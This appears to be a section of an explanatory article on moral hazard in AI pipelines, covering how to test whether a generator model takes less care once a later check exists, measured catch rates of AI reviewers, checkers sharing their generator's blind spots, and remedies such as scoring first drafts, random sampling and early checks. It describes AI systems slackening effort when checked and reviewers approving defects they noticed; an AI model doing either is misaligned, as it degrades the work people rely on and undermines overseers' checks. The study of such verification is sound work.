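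The sentences need to be in the same place in the prompt, because position alone can change accuracy by more than the effect under test. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of getting coding agents to verify their work. One was an instruction to run the finished program and fix any defects. On a set of real software bugs, this instruction raised seven models' average accuracy by 3.9 points when it was in the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. The same words in the user's request lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points. Each model attempted only about 30 tasks, three times each, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

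This test covers only the route in which the generator chooses to take less care. To test the training route, a developer would train two copies of one model, rewarding one for its drafts and the other for the corrected text, and compare their first drafts. To test the builder route, a developer need only run every new version of the generator on a fixed set of tasks, without the check, and keep the scores. A person cannot do the same task four times afresh, so an experimenter testing human generators has to randomise people or tasks instead.

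### How many items the test needs

Suppose accuracy is 80% when the generator isn't told of a later check and 77% when it is. If each condition gets different items, the builder needs about 2,900 items per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Some of the noise comes from chance differences in how hard the two sets of items are.

Using the same items in every condition, called pairing, removes that part. The number of items needed then depends on how often an item changes between right and wrong. If 10% of items are right only without the check and 7% are right only with it, accuracy falls by three points and the builder needs about 1,500 items. If the figures are 4% and 1%, accuracy falls by the same amount, but about 430 items are enough. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured more than 100,000 pairs of models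 and found that pairing typically halves the variance, which corresponds to the 1,500-item case.

A model's answers also vary from run to run, and averaging several runs of each item reduces this noise. In Wang's example of a model that solves half of the problems in HumanEval, another model's score has to differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one, but by only 2 to 4 when the comparison also averages repeated runs. Repeated runs reduce the number of answer keys needed but not the number of drafts, because ten runs of one item are less informative than one run each of ten items.

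Comparing three conditions with the first takes three tests, which makes a false positive more likely than a single test would. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, recommends analysing all conditions in a single statistical model that allows for differences between items, then correcting for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction, which divides the 5% threshold by three, raises the number of items needed by about a third.

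Published error bars may understate how much noise to expect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. The paper adapts a method that includes a null test, in which two samples from the same model should show no difference, and positive controls, in which a known difference should appear. The builder could add both checks by running the first condition twice and adding a fifth condition that asks for a hasty draft. If the test can't detect the hasty drafts, its failure to detect moral hazard is only weak evidence that there is none.

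### What spoils a before-and-after comparison

Many builders will have only records from before and after they added a check. In those records, changes unrelated to care can look the same as moral hazard.

The tasks may have become harder. If the generator gets 1% of easy tasks and 9% of hard tasks wrong, its overall error rate rises from 1% to 5% when the share of hard tasks rises from zero to half. A builder can correct for this by comparing tasks of the same kind, if someone recorded each task's kind before seeing the result. A switch to a new model is harder to correct for. The new model may make more errors and different kinds of errors, so both p and q can change on the day of the switch.

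More volume also produces more catches. If 1% of items contain an error and the check catches 80% of errors, a rise from 10,000 items to 50,000 increases the number of catches from 80 to 400. Coding tools can cause growth on this scale. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects in which the lines of code added rose by 281% in the first month after the projects adopted the Cursor agent, although the gain faded after two months. The paper also cites data from more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent reviewing each pull request rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Reviews could have taken longer because the drafts were worse or only because they were bigger.

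Finally, recorded errors jump when a company adds a check that logs what it catches, even if the drafts stay the same. If the drafts contain 100 errors and users report one in five, the company counts 20. If a new check then catches and logs 80 of the 100, users report 4 of the remaining 20, and the count rises to 84.

A builder can avoid most of these problems by introducing the check to a random half of the teams or task types first. The other half will have the same new models and growing volume, and graders can score drafts from both halves.

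### How many errors AI reviewers catch

The catch rate is easy to overestimate. Shen and colleagues had three Claude models review 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' own checks. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

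| Wrong patches accepted | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Cost per review, low to high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | $0.044 to $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | $0.023 to $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | $0.002 to $0.008 |

Even the best setting caught only 55% of the wrong patches. At low effort, Opus approved 18 of the 90 patches without any recorded reasoning, and six of those 18 were wrong. A builder who lowers the effort setting to save money may therefore get a reviewer that approves some patches almost unexamined. But Opus accepted 37 wrong patches in total at low effort, so most of its misses came after at least some reasoning.

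In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect and approved the patch anyway. It may have treated the defect as unimportant, and that may often have been correct. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Excluding those 32 patches, Opus's catch rate is 43% at low effort and 65% at high effort, and the difference is no longer statistically clear. A language model made these judgements about the bug reports and nobody checked them, so the true catch rates remain uncertain.

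These errors were also unusually hard to catch, because an earlier set of tests had already missed them. A reviewer would probably catch a larger share of the errors in fresh drafts. In a pipeline with several checks, the builder therefore has to measure each check on the errors that reach it. Multiplying miss rates measured on fresh drafts would underestimate the share of errors that get past every check.

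The catch rate also differs between kinds of error. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest flaw in a chain of reasoning for both people and models to detect, harder than contradictions or invented facts. A generator that takes less care may well leave more things out, so an average catch rate measured on other kinds of error could be badly wrong for that generator.

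A model that solves problems well can still be a poor reviewer. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) compared two models that each answered 803 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly on their own. Both then reviewed a third model's answers, 786 of which were right. Haiku-4-5 repaired 98 wrong answers but spoiled 122 right ones, leaving 762 correct, which was worse than no review. GPT-5.4-mini repaired 93 and spoiled 66, leaving 813 correct. The two repaired similar shares of the wrong answers (46% and 43%), but Haiku-4-5 kept only 84% of the right answers, while GPT-5.4-mini kept 92%.

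A builder can choose between reviewers with fewer answer keys by skipping the questions on which they agree, since those can't show which reviewer is better. On batches of 700 questions, Bui and Mai needed an average of 223 keys to find an option within one percentage point of the best, compared with 599 when they picked questions at random. But this shortcut doesn't measure how many errors escape, because reviewers can agree on a wrong answer. In Bui and Mai's study of 48 reports on electricity demand, two ways of choosing the figure to publish agreed on 43 reports, and 35 of those shared figures were wrong.

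### Errors that the generator and checker share

A checker that resembles the generator tends to miss the same things. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small vision-language models answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers. They accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Every model's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own rather than another model's, even though nobody told it which model had written the answer.

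Because a model is lenient towards its own errors, its agreement with itself is weak evidence of quality. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to write something that met a criterion and then judge whether it did. The models that agreed with themselves more often also reproduced more mistakes from a list that doctors had validated. The study is observational, though, and within a single model, greater consistency on a topic did not predict more mistakes on it.

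Using a different model as the checker may help. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three leading models checked work against lists of requirements, and their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% for research tasks and 21% for coding. This suggests that combining checkers could catch more errors, but the paper compares checkers with each other, not with the generator.

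Repeating one check on several drafts adds much less. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied groups of eight answers to the same question, a setup used in a common form of reinforcement learning. The verifier's errors within a group were correlated at 0.53, so the eight answers gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for simple formatting problems and highest for answers that the verifier had to parse, such as fractions.

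Builders can also make errors more independent by having the same work done in two different forms. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications, either twice in one language or once in each of two deliberately different ones. When both versions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25% of the time with one language and 22% with two. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 10% to 6%. The gains are modest, and the pipeline must do the work twice.

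### Making first-pass errors cost something

The most direct remedy is to **score the first draft**, penalizing the generator for errors even if the check repairs them. Scoring a random sample of drafts can be enough. The earlier worked example had a catch rate of 80% and no penalty for a caught error. Suppose someone now grades one draft in ten and adds a penalty of 200 for each error in it. This raises the expected penalty for an error by 20, from 20 to 40. First-pass errors fall from 5% to 2.5%, and escaped errors from 1% to 0.5%.

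Evidence from both people and models supports scoring drafts separately. People monitoring an automated system kept up their effort when they expected individual feedback, and SCoRe's first answers did not get worse when training rewarded them separately. This remedy requires an independent measure of draft quality, which may need expensive human graders. Scoring drafts can also waste effort if the check would have repaired the same errors with less work.

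A builder can instead **return caught errors to their author**. For a person, having to fix them is a penalty. A language model with no memory of earlier tasks can fix the current draft, but it won't learn from the errors unless the builder adds them to its training or instructions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with a separate critic, a cheaper model that examined the agent's finished work, ran its own tests and sent back its findings. In one case, Qwen3.7-Max modernised a COBOL program, and the new version passed the agent's own tests. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the new program printed a minus sign where the old one would not. Qwen3.7-Max then fixed the fault and passed the benchmark's tests.

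Across four versions of this review, average accuracy rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points on command-line tasks and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on software bugs. Total cost rose by 13% to 25% on the command-line tasks and by at most 4% on the software bugs. Rejecting the agent's work without a critic and telling the agent to keep going raised accuracy by 2.1 to 6.2 points and costs by 48% to 76%. Returning work also takes time, and one agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair. All these gains are in final accuracy, so they don't show that any agent drafted more carefully.

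### Changing what the generator expects

**Not announcing the check** is easy if the generator is a model, since the builder only has to delete a sentence from the prompt. But this only keeps the generator from choosing to take less care because of the check. Training or the builder's own decisions can still make it less careful. The prompt experiments described earlier mostly found small changes in accuracy, so hiding the check would probably improve current models' accuracy very little. Employees usually find out about a secret check, and telling them that nobody will review their work is dishonest.

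**Checking a random sample** leaves the generator unable to predict whether a given error will be repaired. Whether this helps depends on how much a caught error counts against the generator. In the worked example where caught errors don't count at all, checking a random quarter of the items instead of all of them lowers first-pass errors from 5% to 1.25%, and errors still escape in 1% of items. If a caught error counts as much as an escaped one, sampling doesn't reduce first-pass errors, and escaped errors rise from 0.2% to 0.8%.

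Sampling works only if the generator can't tell which items the checker will see. Even then, it is risky when one uncaught error could do great harm. In that case, a builder can check every item and use the random sample only for grading first drafts.

### Blinding the checker

A checker that sees the generator's reasoning or conclusions may simply follow them. Hiding these is meant to keep the catch rate from falling, but it does not make the checker independent if both are the same model. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases.

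Jin and colleagues got better results with a narrower question. The model identified a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without seeing either answer. In a first trial, this check overturned 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, along with 12% of the right ones. The method therefore suits tasks in which a false alarm does much less harm than a missed error.

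Zhang and colleagues tested a weaker form of blinding, in which the critic based its tests on the task alone rather than on both the task and the agent's claims about its work. Results were 1.0 to 1.5 points better in three comparisons and 2.2 points worse in the fourth, so the change had no clear effect. Giving the critic a full record of the agent's actions raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% and did not consistently improve results. Showing a critic only the task and the finished changes therefore seems a sensible starting point.

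A builder who hides the author's reasoning from the checker should still record who wrote each draft, so that errors can be traced.

### Checking earlier in the chain

When several agents work in sequence, an early error becomes harder to find as later agents build on it. For example, a wrong cost figure is easier to spot on its own than in a paragraph explaining why costs rose. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied a pipeline in which a Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer turned them into prose and a Reviewer edited the result. The researchers planted 346 wrong numbers in the Researcher's output. GPT-4o, without access to the correct figures, detected 72.0% of them at that point, 60.4% after the Analyst, 53.2% after the Writer and 50.9% after the Reviewer.

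They then tested where to put an automatic check of the numbers. With no check, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report. With one check at the end, 58.4% did, and with a check at each of the three handoffs, only 16.2% did.

The comparison exaggerates the importance of timing, because the final check could detect errors but not correct them. In the first experiment, a similar program that matched numbers against the correct figures still found 67.1% of the errors in the Reviewer's output, so an end check that sent the report back might have done much better. Singh and Pawar's check at the last handoff appears to have found roughly four in ten of the errors still in the text. They argue that the last handoff is a poor place for a check because theirs found only 10.7% of the errors there, but that figure appears to be a share of all 346 errors, and only about a quarter of those were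 still in the text by then.

However, the report's internal consistency was rated lower with early checks, averaging 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44 with the end check. In about a third of the cases where a check intervened, it removed the incorrect number but the next agent didn't insert the correct one, which left a gap in the report.

An early check also helps with moral hazard because it is still obvious which agent made the error. By the end of the chain, the Researcher, Analyst and Writer have all contributed to a wrong paragraph, and the builder may not know whose draft to send back. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) applies early checks to programming. It checks the specification, the plan and the task list before an agent writes any code, so it can catch a reference to a nonexistent file while the mistake is still one line in a plan. It also keeps the usual tests at the end.

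### When to accept a weaker first draft

A builder may reasonably accept more first-pass errors if the check is cheap, its catch rate has been measured reliably, and it doesn't share the generator's blind spots. Suppose one generator costs $0.10 per item and gets 1% of items wrong, while another costs $0.02 and gets 5% wrong. The check catches 80% of errors from either, and each repair costs $1. For 10,000 items, the first generator costs $1,000 plus $80 in repairs, and 20 errors escape. The second costs $200 plus $400 in repairs, and 100 escape. The cheaper generator saves $480 but lets through 80 more errors, so it is worth using if each escaped error costs less than $6, including the harm to users.

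The answer changes if the generator and checker share blind spots. If the check catches only half of the cheaper generator's 400 additional errors, 220 errors escape in total, 200 more than with the more expensive generator. The saving rises to $600 because there are fewer repairs to pay for, but the cheaper generator is worth using only if each additional escaped error costs less than $3. This case would look better than the first in the checker's log, which would show 280 repairs instead of 400.
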